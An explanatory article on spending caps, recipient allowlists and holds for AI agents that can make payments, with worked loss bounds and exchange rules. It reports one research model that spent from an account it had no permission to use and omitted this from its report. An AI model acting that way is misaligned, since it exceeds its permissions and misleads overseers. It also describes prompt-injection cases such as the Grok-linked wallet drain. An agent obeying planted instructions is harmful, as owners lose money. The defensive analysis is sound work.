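# Withdrawal holds, allowlists and step-up authentication for irreversible actions by AI agents

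## Irreversible actions and how an AI agent goes wrong

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use withdrawal holds, allowlists and step-up authentication to limit theft from customers' accounts, usually alongside a fourth control, limits. A limit caps the amount of each action, or the total amount or number of actions over a period such as a day. An allowlist contains the approved recipients, and the system blocks transfers to anyone else. A hold is an enforced wait between a request and its execution, during which the account holder can cancel. Step-up authentication requires extra proof of consent, such as a fingerprint or a code from a separate device, but only for actions that the system flags as risky. All four controls act before the money leaves, so they matter most when it can't be recovered afterwards.

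Institutions built these controls for human customers, and most evidence of their effect comes from fraud against people, but some requests now come from software. An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending email and making payments. A chatbot stops after answering a question. Meta's agent Muse, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, breaks a larger goal into a plan, keeps working after the user closes the app, and comes back when something changes or a step needs approval. The agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for, whose money or data is at stake.

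### What agents can spend

Ordinary consumers can already let an agent spend their money. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Previously, only the $100 tier had them. The same release brought Dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. A Dot can make purchases, send email and browse the web, depending on which accounts and services the user connects, so its spending power depends heavily on what those accounts allow.

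Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, pays through Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. At the million or more businesses that accept Link, Muse uses a payment method the owner has saved there. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card for each approved purchase. The owner approves each total in the chat, and Muse never has the underlying card details. Owners can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives told Axios they worried that people who must confirm every small action may start to confirm by reflex.

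Other agents hold money directly in a cryptocurrency wallet, which is software that stores the secret keys used to sign transfers. Anyone who can use the keys can move the funds. *Agentic Wallet Security* (2026), a blog post by QuillAudits, a firm that sells security reviews of such products, dates Coinbase's Agentic Wallets to February 2026 and also lists an Agent Wallet from MetaMask. Both let software move assets without a human signing each transaction. A careful design gives the agent only a temporary key, limited to a set amount and a short time, and no access to the master key.

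A wrong purchase through Muse and a wrong transfer from a crypto wallet may cost the same, but the owner has a better chance of recovering the money from the purchase because crypto transfers usually can't be reversed.

### Getting the money back

A payment is final once the system that carried it will no longer reverse it. After that, the sender can get the money back only if someone agrees to return it or someone with power over the recipient's account takes it.

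In practice, card payments can be reversed for the longest time, because of the chargeback. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, usually claiming that they never authorised the payment, or that the goods did not arrive or were not as described. That bank pulls the money back through the card network from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence.

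An agent's mistake fits these grounds badly. If an agent orders forty chairs when its owner wanted four, the merchant has still delivered what was ordered, and the owner did give the agent the means to pay. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats disputes between users and their banks as largely settled. Users who share their login details with another person or an AI agent generally bear the resulting losses, except where the bank had been told that they had withdrawn permission or where it broke its own security procedures. Goodwin sees greater legal risk in disputes between the user and the platform that runs the agent. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for consumers "murky".

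Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, records what each party saw. That record can help to reconstruct a disputed purchase, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that it doesn't help an owner whose agent bought something the owner had not approved. Contracts provide some of the remaining protection. Muse purchases carry Link's cover, which, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout*, includes lost or damaged items, fee-free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. An owner with that cover can probably return the surplus chairs, if chairs are eligible.

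Bank transfers are harder to reverse. Holvi, a provider of business accounts, tells customers that it cannot automatically cancel a transfer once they have confirmed it, while a refund of a direct debit, where the payee collects the money, is "often much easier". The sender of a transfer through SEPA, the common scheme for payments in euros, can ask for a recall. The French banking standards body's *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (CFONB, 2025) describes this as a request for a refund that the receiving bank may accept or refuse, and that takes a good deal of manual work. Qonto's *How to request a recall of funds?* gives customers thirteen months from the date of the transfer to ask, but the recipient normally has to consent. If the recipient refuses or fails to answer in time, the recipient keeps the money. Tazapay, a payments company, says that the receiving bank has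 fifteen banking business days to reply, and that a bank may be able to debit the account without consent where fraud is confirmed or local law allows it. A recall does not help if the recipient has already withdrawn the money or moved it on, which a thief has every reason to do at once.

The American procedure for stolen transfers starts with a freeze because speed matters. Under the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a dedicated team checks whether a reported transfer meets its criteria, passes the details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. In 2025 the process handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted theft, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), as cited by the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026). That is better than the recall rules alone would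 suggest, but these were selected cases, averaging close to $300,000 each, which somebody noticed and reported to the FBI. A household that loses $900 and finds out two weeks later should not expect to get 58% of it back, especially since frozen money still has to be returned to the victim.

On a blockchain, there is usually no bank that can reverse a transfer. A blockchain is a ledger kept jointly by many independent computers, which accept a transfer if the right key signed it, even if the key's holder was tricked or robbed, or mistyped. Once a wallet has signed and broadcast a transfer, recovery depends on "counterparties, public pressure, or law enforcement", according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them, and an exchange that receives stolen funds can block the account they land in, but the victim has no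 right to demand either.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. An action is irreversible, for practical purposes, when the person harmed cannot undo its effect with reasonable expense and effort. A bank transfer is recoverable while the money sits in the receiving account, but the money may be lost an hour later. A small loss may not be worth recovering. AARP, the American organisation for older people, recalls that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and disputing that charge could easily take more of the owner's time than the eggs were worth. Recovery also depends on who received the payment. Whatever the payment system, a merchant with a reputation to protect is more likely to return the money than an anonymous stranger. The same test applies outside payments, for instance to an agent that deletes its owner's only copy of a file.

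### Three failure cases

An agent's owner can lose money in three ways, and a control that stops one may not stop another. With a compromised agent, an attacker steers the agent through planted instructions, stolen credentials or altered software. A mistaken agent takes a wrong action with no attacker involved. A deceived owner is tricked into approving a harmful action, which the agent then carries out as asked.

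The best-documented mistake was made by Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own crypto wallet and social media account. Its owner, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, published a first-hand account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, as pashpashpash. Pash gave the agent $50,000 in February 2026 and left it to do as it liked. Other people created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the total supply. The agent got into the habit of sending a few hundred dollars' worth of the token to strangers who begged for money. Then a software error left the agent's running conversation impossible to load, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent rebuilt its habits from old transcripts, but nothing it read recorded that it already held a large stock of tokens. When the next stranger asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 of the token, checked its balance only after the purchase,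 assumed that all 52 million tokens in it came from that purchase, and sent them all.

Pash valued the loss at about $450,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, puts it at $441,000. Both are paper values, and the recipient made only about $40,000 by selling, according to *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*. That article also mentions speculation that the episode was a publicity stunt. Pash's technical explanation is detailed enough to make an ordinary bug more likely, though he is the only source for most of it.

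Even at a tenth of the headline figure, the case shows that an owner's exposure can grow beyond the original deposit. Pash may have thought $50,000 was the most he could lose, since he had put in that much, but the wallet had since received assets he had not bought. A wallet-enforced limit of, say, $500 per transfer would have blocked the error and still allowed the agent's usual gifts. An allowlist would also have blocked the error, but it would have blocked every other gift too, because the agent's gifts went to strangers.

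An agent can go wrong without being confused about the facts. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June an OpenAI research model spent nearly worthless test tokens from an account it had no permission to use and left this out of its final report.

Compromise often begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a public post. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. An agent asked to summarise a page may therefore follow a command planted there, using whatever permissions the owner has granted, so the attacker does not need the owner's password.

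That is roughly what happened in May 2026 to a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Bankr, a service that lets people move crypto by writing ordinary sentences on the social network X, had automatically created the wallet for Grok's account. An attacker first expanded what the wallet could do, then posted a disguised payment instruction. Grok replied with the instruction in plain words, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order. It sent the attacker three billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr's founder said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but that the company lost the safeguard when it rewrote the software.

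About 80% of the money came back, a higher share than the FBI managed to freeze through the banks. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr simply announced the return, while a group representing holders of the token said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. If the group is right, the recovery depended on the attacker's failure to hide his identity.

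CryptoSlate argues that recipient allowlists, spending limits and human confirmation would each have changed the outcome, and notes that Bankr's documentation already described recipient allowlists. But confirmation would have needed someone to give it, and by Bankr's account nobody at xAI administered the wallet. That also left no one to cancel a withdrawal during a hold. A spending limit or an allowlist would have needed someone to set it up, but nobody would have had to be watching that night.

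An attacker can also take over an agent without fooling the model. In March 2025 AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes AIXBT's maintainer as saying that an intruder had got into the dashboard that controls the agent, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". No detailed technical account was available at the time, and the maintainer had an interest in saying that the AI itself was sound. The agent was compromised either way, but the distinction matters for defence because even a model that resisted every planted instruction could not stop someone with access to its controls.

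None of these incidents involves a deceived owner, so the evidence for that case comes from fraud without agents. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people whom it had identified as victims of crypto investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The FBI chose whom to contact, so the percentage does not describe scam victims in general. The difficulty is that a person who does not know they are being defrauded will willingly confirm a payment when asked.

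AI agents can give attackers a new way to get people to approve fraudulent payments. An attacker who has planted instructions in an invoice may not need the agent to pay it, only to present it to its owner as routine. The owner then approves the payment with their own fingerprint, and the bank records that the customer consented.

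## Limits on amount and frequency

Limits on an agent's payments take four main forms. A per-action cap limits the size of each payment, a period cap limits total spending over a day, week or month, and a count limit restricts the number of payments in a given period. A prepaid balance is a separate account or wallet that the owner loads with a fixed sum, so the agent can't access the rest of the owner's money.

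Card issuers offer most of these for ordinary cards. Cross River's *Velocity controls*, a bank's guide for companies that issue cards through it, describes keeping running totals of the amount and number of transactions and automatically refusing transactions that exceed the spending limit. Solaris' *Card spending controls* gives the example of a daily cap on the number of transactions, either for one card or shared among cardholders.

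A per-action cap alone does not limit the total loss from a compromised agent, because an attacker can split a large payment into small ones. If the cap is $500 and the wallet holds $50,000, an attacker can empty it with a hundred payments, which software can send in minutes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, notes that rules applied to one transaction at a time do not account for the running total, so a series of valid payments can exceed what the owner meant to allow.

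The cap is still useful against mistakes, which often consist of one wrong payment, as Lobstar Wilde's did. It also protects against a bad price. Under x402, a protocol that lets a web service demand payment before it answers a request, the service sets the price. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that an agent without a spending limit will pay that price even if it is an error or an attack, and proposes a cap on each call and a daily cap.

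### The loss bound

A period cap does bound the loss, as long as somebody eventually stops the agent. The bound depends on four quantities:

- B, the balance the agent can reach
- L, the period cap
- W, the length of the period, here a rolling window, so that each new payment counts together with everything the agent spent in the preceding W hours
- T, the detection time, from the first harmful payment until someone able to stop the agent does so

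The loss is then at most

**min(B, L × ⌈T/W⌉)**

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. To see why, cut the detection time into consecutive stretches of length W, with a shorter one at the end if W does not divide T evenly. That gives ⌈T/W⌉ stretches. Each fits inside one rolling window, so the agent can spend at most L in it, and it can never spend more than B in total.

For example, an account might hold $50,000 and have a cap of $2,000 per 24 hours. If a compromise begins at 8 p.m. on Friday and the owner stops it at 8 a.m. on Monday, the detection time is 60 hours. Sixty divided by 24 is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so the loss is at most $6,000. An attacker can take that much by withdrawing $2,000 at once, $2,000 after 24 hours and $2,000 after 48.

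The bound moves in steps, so stopping the agent after 50 hours instead of 60 doesn't lower it, but stopping it within 48 hours lowers it by $2,000. Even instant detection after the first payment can't guarantee a loss below $2,000, because the attacker can take the whole first allowance in that payment. In *AESP*, a design for software that checks an agent's payments against its owner's rules, Wang (2026) concedes that a burst of payments can use up the remaining daily budget within seconds. If nobody notices, the attacker empties the account with 25 payments in a little over 24 days.

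Only the balance limits the loss in that last case. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Set Spend Limits for an AI Agent USDC Wallet* (2026), a trade guide, advises owners to keep the prepaid sum small at first, but treats the cap as the real control and the balance as what could be lost without it. That understates the importance of the balance, which still limits the loss when the cap has a bug or the owner is away for a month. Circle's *Agent wallets* advises owners of trading agents to start with small amounts and commit only what they are comfortable spending. But B has to include money that arrives later, such as automatic top-ups or the tokens that strangers gave to Lobstar Wilde.

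A cap that resets each calendar day is looser than a rolling one. A sixty-hour period that begins at 11 p.m. on Monday ends at 11 a.m. on Thursday and touches four dates, so the same $2,000 cap allows $8,000. A calendar cap can give the attacker one extra allowance, which doubles the loss from a quick theft, because one payment just before midnight and another just after take $4,000 within two minutes. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, every date-based interval in its card-issuing service starts at midnight UTC, which is 7 or 8 p.m. in New York.

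An owner can set several period caps at once, in which case the smallest of their bounds applies. The documentation for agent wallets from Circle, the company that issues the dollar-backed token USDC, gives an example with caps of 500 USDC a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month, all on rolling windows. Assuming a 30-day month and a large enough balance, those caps give these bounds:

| Detection time | From the daily cap | From the weekly cap | From the monthly cap | Most the owner can lose |
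|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 1,500 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 days | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the owner checks the account every few days, the daily cap is the main limit on losses. The monthly cap matters for a slow theft that nobody notices.

### Counting payments instead of money

A count limit alone does not bound the loss either, since ten payments of unlimited size can empty any account. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested agents that pay for calls to language models and found that limits on the number of steps or calls let spending exceed the intended dollar cap by up to 1,395%. A count limit does bound the loss when combined with a per-action cap. For example, ten payments a day of at most $200 each total no more than $2,000 a day.

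A count limit is sometimes tighter than an amount cap. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance agent that has to make one payout of 12 units and three of 4 units. Nobody will supervise the agent, so the payer names a replacement recipient for each payout in advance, but allows at most one replacement overall. Suppose the 12-unit payout should go to its replacement, and an attacker controls the agent.

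If the payer enforces the rule by capping the total amount of replacements, the cap must be at least 12 units to allow the largest correction. But three wrong replacements of 4 units also total 12, so the attacker can send the 12-unit payout to its old recipient and the other three to their replacements, misdirecting all 24 units. If the payer instead allows only one replacement, the attacker can misdirect at most 16 units, by sending the 12-unit payout to its old recipient and making one wrong 4-unit replacement. No rule can reduce this loss further without information about which plan is current, because the payer approved a plan with exactly those payments.

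The saving in this example is a third. On larger batches, Zheng and colleagues found reductions of 16 to 17% with amounts adapted from simulated bank transactions, 10 to 13% with a second set of amounts, and under 3% in another test. There is no saving when all payments are the same size. A count limit is therefore an easy addition for an agent whose payments vary widely in size, though most owners will benefit more from a well-chosen period cap.

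### What breaks the bound

The formula assumes a single running total that includes every payment before the money leaves. Several common arrangements violate that assumption.

Separate caps for several agents add up. Five agents, each capped at $2,000 a day, can lose $30,000 in 60 hours if the balance allows it. According to Circle's *Command reference*, each user can have up to five agent wallets. Circle counts a wallet's remaining budget across all the Ethereum-compatible blockchains it supports, so an agent can't get a fresh allowance by switching to another of these blockchains. However, Circle's limits don't apply to a local wallet that the user imports with its own key.

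A shared budget fixes this problem. In Wang's design, a sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and the software deducts each of the sub-agent's payments from the parent's total, so the agents together cannot spend more than the top agent's budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, instead splits the budget. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so giving a sub-agent minus $100 raised the parent's budget by $100. The developers fixed this in the next release.

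**Simultaneous requests.** Suppose $2,000 remains of the day's allowance and two requests for $2,000 arrive together. If the software checks both before it records either, both pass. Khan reproduced this with three agents that shared a cap of 60 units, each unit a thousandth of a cent. Each agent made a call that cost 23 units. All three checked the total before any of them had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs, as one would expect from nearly identical runs of the same program. Khan presents the result as a demonstration of the mechanism, not an estimate of how often it happens.

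A reservation prevents the error. The software checks the remaining budget and sets aside the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt, then later replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost. With a lock and reservations, none of Khan's 30 runs exceeded the cap. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, releases a reservation only if it is certain that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the system charges the full reserved amount. Wang's software keeps the reservation once it has issued a signed payment, even if the payment seems to have failed, because the agent could still broadcast the payment.

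Reservations can waste part of the budget when the final price is uncertain. Khan's software reserved 31 units for each 23-unit call. Two reservations would have exceeded the 60-unit budget, so only one agent could run, although two calls would have used only 46 units. Most purchases have a known price, so the waste should usually be smaller for payments than for calls to a language model.

Card systems can have a milder version of the same problem. Stripe says its running totals are best-effort and can lag by up to 30 seconds. An agent that makes several purchases in that time could exceed its daily cap, so a business that relies on the cap should also add a per-purchase cap. The business can also keep its own running total and approve each purchase in real time, as Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes. It has two seconds by default to answer before Stripe applies the card's standing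 rules.

**Standing approvals.** On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a token's holder can approve another address to withdraw up to a given amount later. Exchanges and other services use these approvals to collect what a user has agreed to pay. The approval moves no money, so a cap that counts only transfers misses it, and the later withdrawal doesn't pass through the owner's wallet software. An attacker can have the agent approve an unlimited amount and collect it after the owner has stopped the agent, so T no longer limits the loss either.

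When an agent submits an approval for USDC or Circle's euro token, EURC, Circle counts the full approved amount toward the spending cap. It advises approving only what each recipient needs. Its policies do not cancel existing approvals, so an owner should revoke them before adding a cap to an old wallet.

**Other assets.** Circle's transfer limits cover only USDC and EURC, so a similar limit would not have counted the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away. Wang's design automatically approves payments only in assets for which the owner has set a limit, but it applies each limit separately. An agent with a $2,000 daily cap in each of three dollar tokens can therefore spend $6,000 a day.

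For a card payment, the issuer first authorises an expected amount, and the merchant collects the final amount a day or two later. Stripe warns that tips and fees added in between can push spending over a limit. In its example, a merchant collects $92 on a $75 authorisation. The owner can dispute the extra $17 within 110 days of the charge clearing.

### Caps in wallets and cards

An owner who sets limits on a Circle agent wallet must set them per transaction, per day, per week and per month, with none larger than the next. An owner who sets nothing gets a default limit of 100 USDC a month, which keeps losses small even if a compromise goes undetected. Stripe's default limit for a new card is $500 a day, which allows up to $2,000 over 60 hours because that period can touch four dates. Circle's default allows 100 USDC over the same period. Circle's policies don't apply on test networks, so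 testing there doesn't show whether the caps work.

Wang's AESP checks more than the amount. For each payment the software asks, in order:

1. Is the amount within the per-payment cap?
2. Is it within the agent's permitted hours?
3. Is the recipient on the allowlist?
4. Is the blockchain on the list of permitted ones?
5. Is the type of operation permitted?
6. If the owner wants to review the agent's first payment, has the agent already made one successfully?
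7. Will enough money remain in the account afterwards?
8. Do the day's, week's and month's totals, including reservations, stay within their caps?

A payment that fails any of these checks goes to the owner for review. The minimum balance in the seventh check lowers B. An agent that must leave $45,000 of a $50,000 balance untouched can lose at most $5,000. The permitted hours give limited protection, because an attacker can still spend the full daily allowance during them, even in the first minute.

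The daily and weekly caps use rolling windows, but the monthly cap follows the calendar. An agent can have several policies, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. If an owner adds a strict policy and forgets to remove a generous one, any payment the generous policy allows will still go through. Circle and Stripe apply the strictest limit when limits overlap, which is safer for owners who don't review their settings often.

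Wang aims to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones, and describes a test with 1,500 synthetic requests, but has not yet reported results. About 50 of the test's 1,000 attack requests, taken individually, pass every check. They include rapid series of payments that use up the daily allowance within minutes. Checks on amounts cannot tell such payments from an agent's ordinary work, so the budget has to be small enough that losing all of it would be tolerable.

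Payment cards can limit individual purchases. Stripe offers single-use virtual cards, and a business can restrict a card to certain kinds of merchant, such as airlines and hotels for an agent that books travel. To get a virtual card from Link, the consumer wallet that Muse uses, an agent must state the amount, the context, and the merchant's name and web address, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*. Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, a directory entry for an add-on to its Claude models, lists single-use cards and cards locked to one merchant.

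A thief can't use a stolen single-use card number once the agent has used it, and can use a merchant-locked card only at that merchant. A merchant lock won't stop an agent from ordering forty chairs instead of four from the right shop, but a spending cap set at the price of four chairs would.

An owner with many cards could lose up to the total that all the active cards allow. The Privacy.com add-on includes tools for creating cards and changing their spending limits, so a compromised agent with access to all of the tools could increase the amount it can spend unless an account-wide limit prevents it. Stripe's cardholder limits apply across all of a person's cards, and purchases on an old card still count toward the limits on its replacement.

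### The cost of a cap and how to choose one

A cap low enough to matter will also stop some legitimate payments. Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated payment system in *APEX* with caps of $10 per request and $100 a day. In each run of the scenario meant to represent normal use, the agent made 20 requests. The first ten used up the budget, and the system refused the rest. Uddin and colleagues describe the refusals as intentional, which is fair, but an owner whose agent stops halfway through its normal work would probably raise the cap.

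Large, infrequent payments cause most of the difficulty in setting limits. Suppose an agent spends about $40 a day on groceries and small bills, and pays rent of $1,800 once a month. A daily cap must be at least $1,800 to allow the rent, which also lets an attacker take $1,800 every day. Adding a monthly cap of $3,500 still allows all the normal spending and reduces the possible loss over 60 hours from $5,400 to $3,500. It is better to exclude the rent from the agent's ordinary allowance and require separate approval for it. The daily cap can then fall to perhaps $150, and the possible loss over 60 hours to $450.

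Past spending can show where to set the cap. Stripe suggests flagging purchases well above a cardholder's historical average, which is reasonable for an alert. But the average makes a poor cap, because spending is well below it on most days and far above it on a few. In the example, the average is $100 a day, and a cap at that level would block the rent and quite possibly a large grocery order.

A more useful method is to take several months of legitimate payments, add each one to the payments made in the 24 hours before it, and count how many payments each possible cap would have blocked. Suppose that over 180 days a cap of $300 would have blocked six rent payments and three flight payments. If the owner is willing to approve nine payments by hand in six months, $300 is a workable cap, and the loss over 60 hours is at most $900. A cap of $2,000 might have avoided all nine approvals, but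 it would raise the possible loss to $6,000.

A new agent has no such record, and its owner's own history may be a poor substitute if the agent buys more often or in smaller amounts. A low initial cap is then safer, and the owner can raise it when refusals become a nuisance, as long as the agent cannot raise it itself.

The owner also has to decide how much they can afford to lose. If they can afford to lose $1,500 and might take 60 hours to notice a problem, they should set a daily cap of no more than $500, because an attacker could spend three daily allowances in that time. If the agent's normal work needs $800 a day, the owner can keep less money in the account, move the larger payments elsewhere, or make sure that someone can stop the agent within 24 hours. With the last option, the attacker gets only one allowance, so an $800 cap limits the loss to $800.

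## Allowlists of approved recipients

An allowlist can prevent a theft that a limit would only reduce. Suppose a wallet can send money only to the landlord's account and the owner's savings account. A compromised agent can still make payments the owner doesn't want, but the attacker gets nothing unless they control one of those accounts or can add their own to the list. The protection therefore depends on how recipients are added. An allowlist also makes a mistaken overpayment easier to recover, because the money goes to someone the owner knows.

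### Adding an address to an exchange list

Cryptocurrency exchanges usually call the list a whitelist or an address book. At Bitfinex, the owner sets one up in five steps:

1. Turn off withdrawals for every currency.
2. Turn them back on for the currencies needed, and enter one or more approved addresses for each.
3. Save the change and enter a code from a second factor, such as an app on a phone.
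4. Open the email that Bitfinex then sends, and follow its link to the account's security page.
5. Check the new list there and confirm it.

The first step matters because an exchange customer can swap one currency for another. If the owner allowlists a Bitcoin address but leaves other currencies unrestricted, an attacker can convert the bitcoin to one of those currencies and withdraw it to any address. Bitfinex warns that the list truly improves security only if it covers every currency. Bitfinex also offers an address book, which stores addresses but doesn't restrict withdrawals.

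The email alerts the owner that someone is changing the list, and it forces an attacker to have access to the mailbox as well as the second factor. An owner who connects the exchange account and the mailbox to the same agent loses much of that protection, because an attacker who can direct the agent can have it open the email and confirm the change.

Some exchanges also let software add addresses. *Add addresses*, part of Coinbase's July 2026 developer documentation, describes how a program can do this with an API key (a password for software) on Coinbase Exchange, the company's trading platform. On Coinbase Prime, its service for institutions, a program can submit a new address, but authorised users must approve each entry in the Prime interface. The Prime arrangement suits an agent better because the agent can request new recipients but not approve them.

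### How long a new address has to wait

Many exchanges also make a new address wait before its first withdrawal, which gives the owner time to notice an address they didn't add.

| Exchange | Wait | What is on hold | When it applies | Rule as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Exchange | 48 hours | The new address | When the owner has turned the list on | May 2024 |
| Gemini, one user | 7 days | The new address | Only if the owner opts in | November 2026 |
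| Gemini, several users | 7 days | The new address, which a second administrator or manager must also approve | Always | November 2026 |
| Bitfinex | 5 days | All withdrawals | When the owner changes an existing list or reopens a currency | July 2026 |

The Coinbase figure is the least certain. The company's July 2026 documentation still includes a field for when a new address stops being pending, so there is probably still a wait, but the documentation doesn't give its length.

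Gemini's seven-day wait doesn't apply to every customer. According to Gemini's *Address Book*, a customer with a single-user account who hasn't opted in can withdraw to a new address immediately. These rules also don't cover customers in the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area, for whom Gemini has separate instructions. Shakepay has a shorter wait of 24 hours for each new address once the customer has turned on enforcement, according to its *How to enforce the address book*.

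Bitfinex's rule is the most disruptive, because it freezes the whole account. If an owner adds a supplier to an existing list on Friday, the agent can't withdraw to anyone until Wednesday. At Gemini, withdrawals to existing addresses continue while a new one is on hold. One advantage of the freeze is that an owner whose regular payments suddenly stop is likely to look at the account. Bitfinex imposes no hold when the owner first restricts a currency that was open to any address, since that change only tightens security.

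Turning on an allowlist can also approve an attacker's address. Coinbase Exchange immediately approves every address already saved in the account, as well as any address added in the next eight hours. At Gemini, addresses saved before the owner turned on the waiting period remain usable. Someone who turns on these protections because they suspect a break-in should first delete unfamiliar addresses and, on Coinbase Exchange, check again after eight hours.

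Waiting periods also delay legitimate payments. In *Understanding Allowlists, Approved Addresses, Address Whitelists and Security Holds*, The Giving Block advises cryptocurrency donors to allow for these delays when planning last-minute gifts at the end of the year. With a seven-day wait, a donor who adds a charity's address on 28 December can't give until 4 January.

### Lists that refuse and lists that exempt

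With the lists described so far, the exchange refuses withdrawals to anyone not listed. European banks also keep lists of approved recipients, but use them to decide which payments can skip authentication. A European rule called strong customer authentication requires two independent factors for an electronic payment, such as a PIN and the customer's phone, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers "trusted beneficiaries". The customer adds a payee to the list using both factors, and the bank may skip authentication for later payments to that payee. The customer can still pay anyone else by authenticating as usual.

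A restrictive list blocks a payment to an attacker's account. With an exempting list, the bank asks the owner to authenticate the payment, and a deceived owner may do so. The allowlist in Wang's AESP is closer to an exempting list, since payments to unlisted recipients go to the owner for review.

Official fraud figures exist for allowlists that exempt payments from extra authentication. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, credit transfers to trusted beneficiaries had a fraud rate of about 0.004% by value in 2024, or roughly €40 per €1 million sent. The rate for all credit transfers was 0.001%, or roughly €10 per €1 million. Because both rates are rounded, the first could be anywhere from about two to nine times the second.

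These figures measure fraud on payments to listed payees where the bank skipped authentication. They don't show that approved-recipient lists make fraud more likely, or that restrictive lists fail. Under the trusted-beneficiary exemption, customers can still pay payees who aren't on the list, so the figures don't measure the thefts that a restrictive list would have blocked.

Large company payments also skew the comparison with all credit transfers. By value, one company payment of €1 million counts as much as a thousand household payments of €1,000. Transfers exempt because they used secure corporate systems had a fraud rate of about 0.0001%, which pulls down the overall average. A fair test would compare payments of similar size by similar customers, with and without the exemption.

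The pattern isn't consistent across payment types. For remote card payments, such as online purchases, the fraud rate under the same exemption fell from 0.19% in the second half of 2022 to 0.02% in the second half of 2024, below the 0.033% rate for all card payments in 2024. For electronic money, the exempt payments had a slightly higher fraud rate, at 0.023% against 0.018%.

The credit-transfer figure is still a reason to be careful about who goes on a list. A scammer who persuades a customer to add them as a trusted beneficiary may be able to collect several payments without the customer authenticating again. A restrictive list has the same weakness once the owner approves the wrong recipient.

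### Lookalike addresses

Restrictive lists work well against a common trick with cryptocurrency addresses. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal characters after its prefix, and wallet software often shows only the first and last few. An attacker finds a regular payment on the public ledger and generates an address with the same visible characters as the real recipient's. The attacker then makes a tiny transfer so the lookalike appears in the victim's transaction history, and waits for the victim to copy it.

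An attacker needs about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average to match four characters at each end of an address, which a computer can manage. Matching all 40 characters would take around 10⁴⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. An allowlist compares the whole address, so it blocks a payment to the lookalike even if a person or an agent would have overlooked the difference.

An allowlist doesn't help if someone copies a thief's lookalike address while adding a recipient, because every later payment to that entry goes to the thief. An agent told to "add the address we paid last month" could easily make this mistake if it searches the transaction history. It should get the address from the recipient or from a record that strangers can't write to.

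When an address is supposed to be the owner's own, proof of ownership can catch a lookalike address copied by mistake. Gemini requires customers in Singapore to verify a wallet they control, either with a small deposit or by signing a message with the wallet's key. A customer who has copied a lookalike doesn't have the key to sign for it. For someone else's address, the owner can send a small amount and ask the recipient, through a channel they already use, whether it arrived.

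### When a supplier's bank details change

A company that has paid the same supplier for years may receive an email giving a new account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or the email may be part of an invoice scam, in which a fraudster persuades the victim to redirect a legitimate payment to an account the fraudster controls.

An allowlist of account numbers stops a redirected payment, at least at first, but a list of supplier names may not if the agent can fill in whatever account number the latest invoice contains. Even the stricter list only moves the decision to trust an account to the time when someone updates the list. If the agent is allowed to edit the list after reading an email, the list offers almost no protection, because the fraudster can write the email.

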